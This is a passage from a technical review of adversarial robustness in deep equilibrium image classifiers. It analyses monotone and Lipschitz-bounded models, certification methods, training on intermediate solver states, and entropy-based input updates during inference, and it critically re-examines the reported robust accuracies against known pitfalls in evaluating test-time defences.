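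Chu and colleagues did not report results for AutoAttack, the gradient-free Square attack or any attack on intermediate states. Until someone runs these attacks, LyaDEQ's robust accuracies are best read as loose upper bounds.

### Monotone and Lipschitz-bounded DEQs

Restricting the weights can produce a guarantee that does cover a changed image. Winston and Kolter's monotone DEQ uses the layer f(z; x) = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is an activation function such as ReLU, and builds W from two unrestricted matrices A and B:

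$$W = (1-m)I - A^\top A + B - B^\top, \qquad m > 0.$$

For any vector v, the terms in B cancel in vᵀWv and the term in A is never positive, so vᵀWv ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖². This bound holds for every A and B, so training can change both freely.

Now suppose the input changes by δ and the fixed point moves by Δ. ReLU never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1, so each component of its output moves in the same direction as its input, and no further. It follows that

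$$\|\Delta\|^2 \le \Delta^\top(W\Delta + U\delta) \le (1-m)\|\Delta\|^2 + \|\Delta\|\,\|U\|_2\,\|\delta\|,$$

and therefore

$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\|U\|_2}{m}\,\|\delta\|.$$

Setting δ = 0 in the inequality shows that each input has at most one fixed point. Proving that one exists requires a separate argument from monotone operator theory. For nonzero δ, the inequality limits how far an attacker can move the fixed point, which the attractor argument did not do.

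In one dimension, the restriction is a ≤ 1 − m. It rules out max(0, 2z + x), the earlier example of a layer with no fixed point for some inputs. It allows a = −2, where repeatedly applying the layer diverges but a suitable solver still finds the fixed point. The monotone condition is therefore weaker than requiring a contraction, which would limit a to values between −1 and 1.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For the monotone DEQ's fixed point, this constant is at most ‖U‖₂/m. Revay and colleagues designed DEQs whose Lipschitz bound the designer can set in advance. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* reports that they also relaxed the restrictions on the weights by measuring contraction in a learned norm.

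Models with these guarantees have been less accurate and harder to scale. Bai and colleagues list a monotone DEQ with 1 million parameters at 89.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for a multiscale DEQ with 10 million, though the difference in size accounts for some of that gap. Yang and colleagues say they study general DEQs instead because the weight construction is elaborate and certification methods scale poorly.

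### Certificates and measured accuracy

A certificate for an image is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have a certificate and that the model classifies correctly. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a model has 30% certified accuracy and 45% accuracy under PGD at the same limit, its true robust accuracy is between 30% and 45%.

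A Lipschitz bound gives a robustness certificate almost immediately. Suppose the correct class scores 3 points higher than any other, and an input change of Euclidean length 1 can shrink this lead by at most 2 points. Then no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can change the prediction. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per colour value allows larger perturbations, since changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount gives a length of 1.74. Certifying the image at this limit with the same bound would require a lead of about 3.5 points.

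Interval bound propagation, the basis of Wei and Kolter's IBP-MonDEQ, instead tracks a lower and an upper bound for each value. Take the scalar layer with a = −0.5 and b = 1, and let the attacker choose any x between 0.97 and 1.03. The bounds l and u on the fixed point must satisfy

$$l = -0.5u + 0.97, \qquad u = -0.5l + 1.03,$$

which gives l = 0.607 and u = 0.727. They form a fixed-point problem of their own. The true fixed point is x/1.5 and only ranges from 0.647 to 0.687, so the interval is three times wider than necessary. If the decision boundary were at 0.63, the model would resist every allowed perturbation but the method couldn't prove it. With a = −2, the same equations have no valid solution, even though the layer has a unique fixed point for every x. Interval bounds therefore need tighter restrictions on the layer than a monotone DEQ does.

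Random smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and predicts the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation s and the winning class has probability p > 0.5, no perturbation of Euclidean length below sΦ⁻¹(p) can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this bound is 1.16, which covers changes of about 5/255 to every colour value. The evaluator has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence, not certainty. The method is also slow for a DEQ because the solver has to run separately on every noisy copy. Gao and colleagues adapted it to DEQs in 2024 as serialized random smoothing, and *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* credits them with extending provable robustness to large datasets.

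In the LyaDEQ comparison, IBP-MonDEQ's 23.58% on CIFAR-10 is accuracy under PGD rather than certified accuracy, although Wei and Kolter designed the model to provide certificates. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 can't be higher than that and may be much lower. The PGD figure also depends on how accurate the attack's gradients are. Mansingh and colleagues note that studies of DEQ robustness, including Wei and Kolter's, have used approximate gradients in their attacks, which raises concerns about gradient obfuscation. A valid certificate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attack.

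### Lipschitz multiscale DEQs

The ordinary operations of a multiscale DEQ can magnify changes to their inputs. Group normalization, for example, divides by a standard deviation that may be close to zero. With the usual safety constant of 10⁻⁵, it can magnify a change up to 316 times.

*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* replaces these operations with versions whose Lipschitz constants the designer can control. Normalization subtracts the mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation, convolutions have a cap on their norm, and ReLU has a slope below 1. The model also takes a weighted average of a block's input and output instead of adding them. Multiplying the bounds for successive blocks gives a bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer. If L is below 1, the layer is a contraction, so the forward and backward iterations converge to unique solutions. The table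 shows results on CIFAR-10 with normal training.

| Model | Training speed | Accuracy | Average forward iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multiscale DEQ | 1.00× | 93.23% | 17.9 |
| With Jacobian penalty | 2.22× | 91.86% | 7.0 |
| L = 14.43 | 1.28× | 93.73% | 16.0 |
| L = 1.0 | 3.33× | 91.44% | 5.4 |
| L = 0.03 | 4.75× | 90.47% | 2.0 |

The most accurate version has no convergence guarantee, and a strict guarantee lowered accuracy by nearly three percentage points compared with the original. The theoretical bound is also stricter than necessary. Removing the cap on the convolutions from the L = 1.0 model raised accuracy to 91.94% and did not slow training, even though the bound no longer held.

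L limits how much the layer magnifies a change in the state, but not how much it responds to a change in the image. If the layer's output can change by at most K times a change in the image, the fixed point can move by at most K/(1 − L) times that change. At L = 0.03, this limit is about 1.03K, but the construction doesn't keep K small. A certificate would also need a bound on K.

The experiments measured convergence, speed and clean accuracy, so the effect on robustness remains unknown. A strong contraction would at least make robustness easier to measure. With L = 0.03, one application of the layer leaves at most 3% of the starting distance to the fixed point. The intermediate states would be almost identical to the final one, so an attack on the final state would miss little. Exact gradients would also be accurate after a very short solver run, which was not the case in adversarial training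 at 8/7.

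## Training on random states along the trajectory

Yang and colleagues (2023) computed the training loss at a randomly chosen solver state instead of always using the last one. They argue that ordinary adversarial training under-regulates the earlier states, so errors caused by a perturbation can build up as the solver runs. Training on random states was about 30% faster and raised clean accuracy, but its effect on robustness was small and inconsistent.

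### How the effect of a perturbation builds up

Let z_t be the state after t applications of the layer to a clean image x, and let z̃_t be the corresponding state for the perturbed image x + δ. Both start at zero. Adding and subtracting f(z̃_t; x) and applying the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\tilde z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\| \le \|f(\tilde z_t;x+\delta)-f(\tilde z_t;x)\| + \|f(\tilde z_t;x)-f(z_t;x)\|.$$

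The first term on the right is new error, which the perturbed image introduces at every step. The second is accumulated error, which the layer passes on from the previous state.

This becomes a formula if the layer has known Lipschitz constants, A for changes in the state and B for changes in the input. Write D_t for the deviation ‖z̃_t − z_t‖ and let ε be the greatest length of δ. Then D_{t+1} ≤ A·D_t + Bε. Since D_0 = 0, the bound is Bε after one step, Bε(1 + A) after two, and in general

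$$D_t \le B\varepsilon\,(1+A+\dots+A^{t-1}) = B\varepsilon\,\frac{1-A^t}{1-A}, \qquad A<1.$$

The bound rises towards Bε/(1 − A), the earlier limit on how far the fixed point can move. The table splits the bound at the eighth step into its two parts, for B = 1 and ε = 0.03.

| A | New error | Accumulated error | Total after 8 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
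| 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.141 | 0.171 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.030 | 0.202 | 0.232 | 3.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.030 | 0.465 | 0.495 | none |

When A is close to 1, most of the bound comes from accumulated error, which Yang and colleagues want to control. But the deviation can be much smaller than the bound. The scalar layer f(z; x) = az + bx with a = 0.9 and b = 1 reaches the bound exactly. With a = −0.9, A is still 0.9, but each new error partly cancels the accumulated error, and the deviation settles at 0.016 instead of 0.30.

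The derivation also assumes that the model applies the layer repeatedly, but the experiments used Broyden's method. For the scalar layer with a = 0.9, Broyden's method goes from 0 to x and then straight to the fixed point at 10x. A perturbation of 0.03 causes a deviation of 0.03 at the first state and 0.30 at the second. With repeated application, the deviation at the second state would be at most 0.057. Yang and colleagues present the split as a source of intuition, and it shouldn't be read as a prediction of how the deviation grows in their models.

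### Does accumulated error need its own remedy?

In conference slides, Yang and colleagues address the new error by updating the input during inference, and the accumulated error with the random-state loss. However, all of the accumulated error began as new error at an earlier step, so the two sources are hard to separate, and halving B halves both parts of the bound.

A perturbed image moves the fixed point that the solver converges to, so correcting an intermediate state would not by itself protect the final state. Training at intermediate states can therefore help a converged model only by changing its weights. Ordinary adversarial training also changes those weights, and because every step uses the same layer, it already affects the intermediate states indirectly.

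A growing deviation also does not necessarily make an attack more effective, because the differences between images grow as well. After t applications from zero, the scalar layer's state is x(1 − 0.9^t)/0.1. Suppose a clean image has x = 1, the true boundary between two classes is at x = 1.02, and the attacker reaches 1.03. At state 3, the clean image, the boundary and the attacked image are at 2.71, 2.76 and 2.79. At state 8, they are at 5.70, 5.81 and 5.87. The deviation and the clean image's distance to the boundary both roughly double between these states, and the attack succeeds at both.

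### The random-state loss

The training procedure draws a number i from 1 to 8 at random, runs the solver for i iterations and computes the loss on the resulting state. The classifier needs no modification because it already accepts any state as input. Starting at 1 makes sense because state 0 is zero for every image, so it contains no information about the class.

Memory use stays constant because each loss needs only one state. The solver discards earlier states, as usual, and backpropagation goes through the same five unrolled steps as in ordinary training. Averaging the loss over all eight states for every batch would require eight backward passes, or one larger computation that stored the activations for all eight.

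Training gets faster because the solver can stop at state i. It runs for 4.5 iterations on average instead of 8. Yang and colleagues measured the following speeds:

| Training method | Loss at the last state | Loss at a random state | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 30.2 images per second | 39.9 | 32% |
| TRADES | 24.0 images per second | 30.6 | 28% |

At these speeds, 100 epochs of PGD adversarial training on 50,000 images take 35 hours instead of 46.

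In each batch of PGD adversarial training, ten of the eleven solves build the perturbations, and only the last is for the weight update. Shortening only that last solve could make training at most about 10% faster. The speedup was larger, so the attack's solves were probably shorter too, which would mean the perturbations also targeted random states, as the objective implies. If so, it is surprising that this training did not narrow the gap between final-state and intermediate-state attacks.

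### The effect on accuracy and robustness

Yang and colleagues tested the change on DEQ-Large with CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. All the models classify from the second-to-last state. "Strongest PGD" is the lowest accuracy under any of the 144 intermediate-state attacks.

| Training method | Loss computed at | Clean | Final-state PGD | Strongest PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
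| PGD adversarial training | Last state | 77.89 | 50.55 | 49.45 | 47.58 |
| PGD adversarial training | Random state | 78.93 | 51.05 | 48.18 | 48.09 |
| TRADES | Last state | 74.92 | 51.92 | 50.46 | 50.33 |
| TRADES | Random state | 77.64 | 52.67 | 51.10 | 49.64 |

AutoAttack was the strongest attack on all four models, so the last column gives the best estimate of robust accuracy. With the random-state loss, it rose by 0.51 points under PGD adversarial training and fell by 0.69 points under TRADES. These changes are about 50 and 70 of the 10,000 test images, and another training run could plausibly reverse either one. Yang and colleagues describe the loss as an improvement over both baselines, but the TRADES result under AutoAttack contradicts this. Their highest robust accuracy, 51.50%, came from combining the loss with input updates during inference.

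Whether training on random states appears to help depends on the attack. Under final-state PGD, it helped with both training methods. Under the strongest PGD attack, it helped only with TRADES, and under AutoAttack it helped only with PGD adversarial training. Yang and colleagues also plotted validation accuracy during training and found a consistent advantage for the random-state loss, but they measured it with final-state PGD, the only one of the three attacks under which the change helped with both methods.

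Reusing perturbed images from another model would have been even more misleading. The random-state model had 60.00% accuracy on images that fooled the TRADES baseline, nearly nine points higher than its accuracy under PGD attacks designed for it. The new loss changed which perturbations worked but did not make the model much harder to attack.

Clean accuracy showed the clearest benefit, rising by 1.04 points with PGD adversarial training and 2.72 with TRADES. Robust accuracy fell under TRADES, so that result could simply be a different balance between accuracy and robustness. One way to check would be to lower β from the 6 used in these experiments until the baseline's clean accuracy reached 77.64%, and then compare robust accuracy. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that a smaller β would give the same benefits under TRADES as the random-state loss, apart from faster training.

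### Did the trajectories deviate less?

Yang and colleagues compared the clean and perturbed trajectories of the two TRADES models. The relative difference between them was smaller in the model trained on random states, which they cite to explain its greater robustness. This gives some support to the first part of their argument, that the training brings the trajectories closer together. But the same model was slightly less robust under AutoAttack, so the smaller difference did not reliably lead to more correct predictions. They did not report the comparison for PGD adversarial training, where robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose.

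The loss gives only an indirect reason to expect a smaller deviation. In PGD adversarial training, the loss penalizes wrong predictions from perturbed states but never compares those states with the clean ones. TRADES compares the model's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, but two quite different states can give the same prediction.

A small deviation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct prediction. Suppose the state has two components, the classifier uses only the sign of the first, and a clean image with state (0.1, 5) is classified correctly. If an attack moves the state to (−0.1, 5), the relative difference is only 4%, but the prediction is wrong. If the attack instead moves it to (0.1, 10), the relative difference is 100%, but the prediction is still correct.

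Whether the prediction changes depends on how far the state moves towards the decision boundary, compared with its initial distance from the boundary. A deviation shorter than that distance guarantees an unchanged prediction, but the clean prediction may already be wrong. For example, a model that ignored the image would have no deviation and would classify about 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

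Another problem is that relative difference depends on the size of the state. In the scalar example, a shift from 10 to 10.3 is a 3% difference. Adding 90 to every state reduces this to 0.3%, but a classifier that subtracts the 90 makes the same predictions. Training could therefore lower the relative difference without making the model harder to fool.

The earlier results for early-state readout also suggest this. Yang and colleagues expected state 3 of their 2022 DEQ-Large to be less distorted than the final state, but it was easier to attack. If state 3 did deviate less, it must have been closer to the decision boundary or have moved more directly towards it. Measuring the deviation and the distance to the boundary for each image under the same attack would show which.

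### Other losses on intermediate states

Researchers had already trained DEQs on intermediate states for a different purpose, to help the solver converge. Bai, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Equilibrium Optical Flow Estimation*, trained DEQs to estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. They kept the loss at the final state and added a second, smaller one at an intermediate state:

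$$L_{\text{total}} = \|m^*-m_{\text{true}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|m_i-m_{\text{true}}\|^2, \qquad \gamma<1.$$

Here m* is the motion estimate at the final state, m_i is the estimate at state i, and m_true is the correct answer. The final state remains the main target of every update, whereas under the random-state loss it is the target in only one draw out of eight, no more often than state 1.

Bai and colleagues compared this with training on exact gradients at the final state alone. Adding one to three intermediate losses, with a gradient taken through a single application of the layer, reduced the motion error by about 9% and the error in the fixed-point equation by over 60%. Training took over 45% less time, largely because this gradient takes less computation. The benefit to convergence shrank quickly as they added more intermediate losses, which suggests a few are enough. The main experiments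 did not include adversarial attacks.

These results suggest another explanation for any benefit of the random-state loss in adversarial training. Training the layer to predict well after a few iterations favours fast convergence, and better convergence makes the gradients more accurate. The perturbations and weight updates could then improve even if the deviation stayed the same. Yang and colleagues found that the random-state loss stabilized training, but they did not report whether it brought the solver closer to a fixed point.

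In *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) used intermediate states to make inference faster. They ran a trained DEQ and saved its trajectories, then trained a second model to jump from a random state on a trajectory to its end. One part of the loss measures the prediction's distance from the saved final state, another penalizes differences between predictions from neighbouring states, and a third uses the correct labels. With one evaluation of the network, the second model reached 47.12% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.44% for an ordinary multiscale DEQ. With eight evaluations, the figures were 74.04% and 71.29%.

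Lin and colleagues tested accuracy and speed in their main experiments, not robustness. There is little reason to expect their loss to improve robustness, because its target is the final state for whatever image the model receives, even a perturbed one. In the scalar example, a perturbed input of 1.03 would have a target of 10.3, so the second model would learn to reach the attacked fixed point sooner. To train for robustness, one could use the clean image's final state, 10, as the target for the perturbed trajectory. That would penalize the deviation directly, but the model could still lower the penalty by shrinking all its states, so the loss would also need to keep the classes apart.

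## Updating the input during inference to lower prediction entropy

Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper also describes a method that changes the input image while the solver runs, without changing the trained weights. It moves the image in the direction that makes the model more confident in its prediction. Yang and colleagues intended this to weaken a perturbation before its effect builds up. Under AutoAttack, the method raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points for three models and lowered it by 4.3 points for a fourth. It also made inference about eight times slower.

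### Perturbed images give less certain predictions

The prediction entropy of a state z is

$$H(z) = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j \log p_j,$$

where p_j is the probability that the classifier gives to class j when it reads state z, and C is the number of classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With ten classes it peaks at log 10, or 2.30, when all are equally likely.

The solver converges about equally well on clean and perturbed images, so the relative error cannot be used to detect an attack. Prediction entropy is a somewhat better signal. Yang and colleagues measured it at the final state under each of their 144 intermediate-state attacks. On average, over three quarters of clean images had lower entropy than their perturbed copies. The lowest share for any attack was 68.79%, in the model that combined PGD adversarial training with the random-state loss. The difference in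 entropy was not large, reaching at most 0.21 when averaged over the validation images.

This pattern is expected because PGD lowers the probability of the true class. If the model was confident of that class, entropy rises at first and falls again once a wrong class dominates, but adversarial training often keeps a wrong class from dominating. High entropy therefore shows that a prediction is close to a decision boundary, though the prediction may still be correct.

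Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) had already used entropy minimization to defend explicit networks in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*. Their method adjusts the network's normalization layers and the smoothing of the image for each test batch, and they reported that it raised one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7%. A DEQ also makes it possible to intervene partway through the computation, because the image enters at every solver iteration.

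### The algorithm

Yang and colleagues start from an optimal control problem: choose a change to the image at each iteration so that the final state has the lowest possible entropy. Their algorithm simplifies this by lowering the entropy of the current state instead. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Run the solver for two iterations on the current image.
2. Hold the resulting state z fixed and take ten gradient steps on the image:

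$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x - \beta\,\nabla_x H(f(z; x))\big), \qquad \beta = 2/255.$$

3. Recompute the latest state with the updated image, then return to step 1.

Over eight solver iterations, the method updates the image after states 2, 4, 6 and 8, for a total of 40 gradient steps. Because it alternates between updating the state and updating the image, it avoids the coupled iteration that Gurumurthy and colleagues used for attacks.

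The projection Π keeps every pixel value within 8/255 of the image that the model received. An attacker has the same limit, so the updates could in principle undo the perturbation completely. They could also double it, leaving the image 16/255 away from the original. The algorithm does not detect attacks, so it changes clean images too.

Each gradient is computed through a single application of the layer, so its sign can be wrong for the final state. In the earlier two-component layer, increasing the pixel value by one unit raises the sum of the components by 0.6 after one application of the layer but lowers it by 2 at the fixed point. Suppose a larger sum favours the correct class, and state 2 already predicts that class. A step to lower the entropy then raises the pixel value, which moves the final state towards the wrong class.

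### When lower entropy strengthens a wrong prediction

Even with a correct gradient, lowering the entropy can make the prediction worse. The earlier scalar layer, whose fixed point is z = 10x, gives an example. The clean image is at x = 1, the class boundary is at x = 1.02, and an attacker moves the input to x = 1.03. The classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = 10(z − 10.2), and the updates can move x by up to 0.03.

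| Input | x | Fixed point | Probability of the wrong class | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1.00 | 10.0 | 12% | 0.37 |
| Class boundary | 1.02 | 10.2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Attacked image | 1.03 | 10.3 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Attacked image after updates | 1.06 | 10.6 | 98% | 0.09 |

The attacked image has higher entropy than the clean one, as Yang and colleagues observed. But entropy peaks at the boundary, so gradient descent moves x away from it, from 1.03 to 1.06, and the model assigns the wrong class a probability close to 1. A better optimizer would not help, because the clean image, though within the limit, has an entropy of 0.37, higher than the 0.09 at x = 1.06.

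With two classes and input updates only at the final state, small steps that lower entropy never change the predicted class, because entropy peaks at the decision boundary and would have to rise before the prediction could change. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* to a defence that increases a classifier's confidence in its own prediction. They conclude that any measured gain must come from gradient obfuscation, since the decision stays the same.

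The objection applies only partly to the DEQ method, because with three or more classes, a step that lowers entropy can change which class is most probable. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22, and the available change to the image raises the second class's score and lowers the third's by the same amount. This lowers the entropy, and the second class soon overtakes the first. The change corrects the prediction if the second class is the true one, but introduces an error if the first class is.

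The DEQ method also starts at state 2, where the attack may not yet have changed the prediction. Increasing the model's confidence at that point could steer the later states towards the correct class. This is risky because early predictions are less accurate even without an attack. In the normally trained DEQ-Large, clean accuracy at state 2 was about ten points lower than at the final state.

### The argument from dynamical systems

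Yang and colleagues also motivate the method with a theory about a different kind of entropy, that of dynamical systems. Systems with higher entropy tend to have larger Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which nearby trajectories separate. Larger exponents mean less stability, which Yang and colleagues take to mean less robustness. They infer that lowering the prediction entropy should make a DEQ more robust. They do not claim to prove this, and every step of the argument has a gap.

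The argument first goes wrong when it equates prediction entropy with the entropy of a dynamical system. Young's survey *Entropy in Dynamical Systems*, which the appendix relies on, defines the entropy of a map f as the average uncertainty per step about which region of the state space a typical trajectory visits. This definition requires a probability distribution over states that f preserves, meaning that applying f to states drawn from the distribution gives states with the same distribution. Yang and colleagues use the classes as the regions and take the probabilities from the classifier. But the classifier's output for one image describes uncertainty about the label, given a state that is known exactly. It is not a distribution over states, so it cannot be the distribution that the definition requires f to preserve.

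If repeated application of the layer brings every state to z*, the correctly calculated entropy of its dynamics is zero, because the only distribution that f preserves puts all its probability on z*, and a trajectory at z* stays there. This holds for both clean and perturbed images, so updating the input cannot lower this entropy. Prediction entropy can still be above zero. For example, a classifier that gives two classes 50% each at z* has a prediction entropy of 0.69 nats.

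The step from entropy to Lyapunov exponents uses Pesin's formula, which equates a system's entropy with the sum of its positive exponents. The formula requires f to be a smooth, invertible map on a compact space and to preserve a smooth distribution (Hasselblatt and Pesin, 2008, *Pesin entropy formula*). Yang and colleagues mention the smooth distribution but do not show that a DEQ has one. A distribution concentrated at a single point is not smooth. A layer that uses ReLU also may not be invertible, because it can send different states to the same output.

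Without a smooth distribution, the entropy is only bounded above by the sum of the positive exponents, so lowering the entropy does not necessarily lower the exponents. The bound also does not include negative exponents, which are the ones that matter near an attracting fixed point. The scalar layer's exponent is log|a|, which is −0.11 for a = 0.9 and −0.69 for a = 0.5. The entropy is zero in both cases, but with b = 1, the same change in input moves the fixed point five times as far when a = 0.9 as when a = 0.5.

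The last step of the argument, from stability to robustness, fails because Lyapunov exponents measure whether two nearby states converge or diverge under the same image, while an attacker changes the image. The argument that an attracting fixed point makes a DEQ robust fails for the same reason. The method may still work, but the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### Results with and without the random-state loss

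Yang and colleagues applied the updates to the four DEQ-Large models from the previous section. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent with the updates and, in brackets, the change from its accuracy without them. "Strongest PGD" is again the lowest accuracy across the 144 attack settings.

| Training method | Loss computed at | Clean | Strongest PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
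| PGD adversarial training | Last state | 77.51 (−0.38) | 51.62 (+2.17) | 49.31 (+1.73) |
| PGD adversarial training | Random state | 80.63 (+1.70) | 49.22 (+1.04) | 43.79 (−4.30) |
| TRADES | Last state | 73.80 (−1.12) | 51.41 (+0.95) | 50.52 (+0.19) |
| TRADES | Random state | 78.89 (+1.25) | 55.18 (+4.08) | 51.50 (+1.86) |

The AutoAttack column gives the robust accuracy that Yang and colleagues report. On models trained in the ordinary way, the updates improved accuracy slightly with PGD adversarial training and by only 0.19 points with TRADES, or 19 of the 10,000 test images. Yang and colleagues reported no error bars.

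Combining the input updates with the random-state loss had opposite effects under the two training methods. With TRADES, the combination reached 51.50%, the highest figure in the paper and 1.17 points above the baseline without either method. With PGD adversarial training, it reached only 43.79%, 3.79 points below the baseline and the lowest of all eight results. Yang and colleagues suggest that the TRADES penalty on changes in the prediction suits their methods better. That could explain why the combination would help less with PGD training, but not why the updates made the PGD-trained model so much worse.

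The model that the input updates harmed also had the lowest minimum share of clean images with lower entropy than their perturbed copies, at 68.79%. If entropy is a less reliable sign of an attack in that model, the updates might strengthen wrong predictions more often. But the minimum was not much higher in the ordinary PGD-trained model, at 72.98%, and the updates helped there, so this explains at best part of the harm.

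The damage did not show at all under weaker attacks. Under final-state PGD, the PGD-trained combination had 54.91% accuracy, and the updates appeared to have raised it by 3.86 points. The strongest intermediate-state PGD attack lowered accuracy to 49.22%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 43.79%. Since each stronger attack removed another five or six points, there is little reason to think that accuracy could not fall further under an even stronger one.

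For the TRADES combination, Yang and colleagues confirmed that the updates lowered prediction entropy on attacked images at every state after the first, with the largest drop at state 3. The drop was larger than in the ordinary TRADES model, which they cite to explain the larger gain in accuracy. The drop shows that the optimization works, but entropy also falls when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

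### The cost in inference speed

With the default settings, speed fell from 94.9 to 11.7 images per second, so classifying the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 14 minutes instead of under two. The slowdown comes mainly from the 40 gradient steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the layer, while the unmodified solver uses about eight forward passes in total.

Fewer than ten steps per update are enough for most of the benefit. The next table shows the TRADES model with the random-state loss and input updates every second iteration.

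| Gradient steps per update | Accuracy under strongest PGD | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.10 | 94.9 |
| 1 | 54.15 | 42.6 |
| 5 | 55.05 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 55.18 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 55.23 | 7.5 |

A single step gave three quarters of the gain and ran 3.6 times as fast as ten steps. One passage in the paper lists the main setting as 20 steps, but the reported 55.18% matches the ten-step result.

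The timing of the updates mattered more. With ten steps per update, accuracy was 55.07% when the input was updated at every iteration, 54.85% at every fourth iteration, and 52.83% at only the eighth. This fits the idea that an update works best before the attack has taken full effect. The last figure is puzzling because the models classify from the second-to-last state. If that is state 7, an update after state 8 comes too late to affect the prediction, yet accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with no updates. The prediction may have come from a later state than the description implies, or the attacks may have been weaker when updates were used.

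### The record of similar defences

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences that run an optimization during inference, using attacks suited to each, and found all nine less robust than their developers had reported. Five of the nine protected a model that was already robust, and the table gives their accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| What the defence does during inference | Originally reported | Re-evaluated | Same model without it |
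|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the features towards a stable equilibrium | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Makes the image look clean to an attack detector | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Lowers a self-supervised loss on the image | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |

None of these defences improved on the model it protected, and four weakened it. Yet some had larger originally reported gains than the DEQ updates. For the equilibrium defence, the reported gain was about four points under AutoAttack. The DEQ gains may still be real, but given this history, a gain of one or two points needs stronger evidence.

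### Did the attacks account for the updates?

In a fair test, the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, including how changing the image changes the updates. When a defence is hard to differentiate, researchers often use the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but computes the gradient through a simpler function, commonly the identity, which treats the updated image as if it were the original.

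Yang and colleagues did not use BPDA, arguing that the updates lie along the DEQ's forward pass. They cite a comment by Croce and colleagues that BPDA was unnecessary for another defence, which cleans images with a generative model. But Croce and colleagues called it unnecessary because they could compute gradients directly through that defence. When they did, its accuracy fell from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%. Their comment supports replacing BPDA's approximation with direct gradients, but it does not justify leaving the defence out of the gradient.

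As described, the published attacks on the DEQ did not differentiate through the input updates. They backpropagated only through the unrolled steps that follow a chosen state, which do not include the gradient steps that changed the image. They may have used the updated image when applying the layer and held the updates constant, which would amount to BPDA with the identity function, but the description does not make this clear.

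Such an approximation can still be effective. One of the nine defences closely resembles the DEQ method. It adds a correction to each layer's activations and optimizes the corrections during inference. Croce and colleagues attacked it with a gradient that held the optimized corrections constant, and accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5% at a perturbation limit of 2/255. However, that model had no adversarial training, so the same approximation could be a less revealing test of a robust DEQ.

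Yang and colleagues also transferred attacks between their four TRADES models, with and without the updates. Perturbations made for the model without updates were almost exactly as effective as those made for the protected model itself:

| Protected model | Attack made without updates | Attack made with updates |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, loss at last state | 51.58 | 51.41 |
| TRADES, loss at random state | 55.19 | 55.18 |

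Yang and colleagues point out that the strongest attack on each model was one made for that model. For the second model, though, that attack succeeded on only one more test image than the next strongest. Croce and colleagues advise that an attack designed for a defence should be stronger than one that ignores it. Here the two were almost equally strong, which suggests that the attacker gained almost nothing from access to the updates. Either the updates offer little to exploit, or the attacks did not exploit them.

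The transferred attacks also used only PGD. AutoAttack had done more damage to the models without updates, so perturbations from a stronger attack might have transferred better. When Croce and colleagues re-evaluated the equilibrium defence, it kept 60.9% accuracy on images transferred from AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails. Accuracy fell to 52.2% when they instead transferred perturbations that raised the loss as far as possible, whether or not these had fooled the original model.

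AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD did somewhat more damage to the best model than ordinary PGD at the strongest setting, but it used the same incomplete gradient. The Square attack did much less damage than either. Yang and colleagues consider this reassuring because explicit networks also tend to resist Square better than PGD.

Square is a weaker check than usual on this defence because it relies on the model's class scores. Croce and colleagues warn that making a classifier highly confident almost everywhere can hamper both score-based and gradient-based attacks, and they recommend adding RayS, which uses only the predicted label. On the confidence-raising defence in the table above, RayS gave 66.6% both with and without the defence. Yang and colleagues did not report results for RayS, or for Square on the same DEQ without updates, so we cannot tell from either attack whether the updates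 helped.

A stronger test would backpropagate through the updates. This requires second derivatives of the entropy and a lot of memory, but one could start with the single-step version, which keeps most of the reported gain. Croce and colleagues did this for another defence with a single update step, and its accuracy fell from a reported 65.07% to 12.6%. For longer optimizations, they also found an attack that needs less computation, which averages the gradients at all the intermediate images. It reduced one defence's accuracy from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%, and it would also apply to a DEQ that changes its image four times before making a prediction.

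## Comparison with explicit networks of similar size and compute

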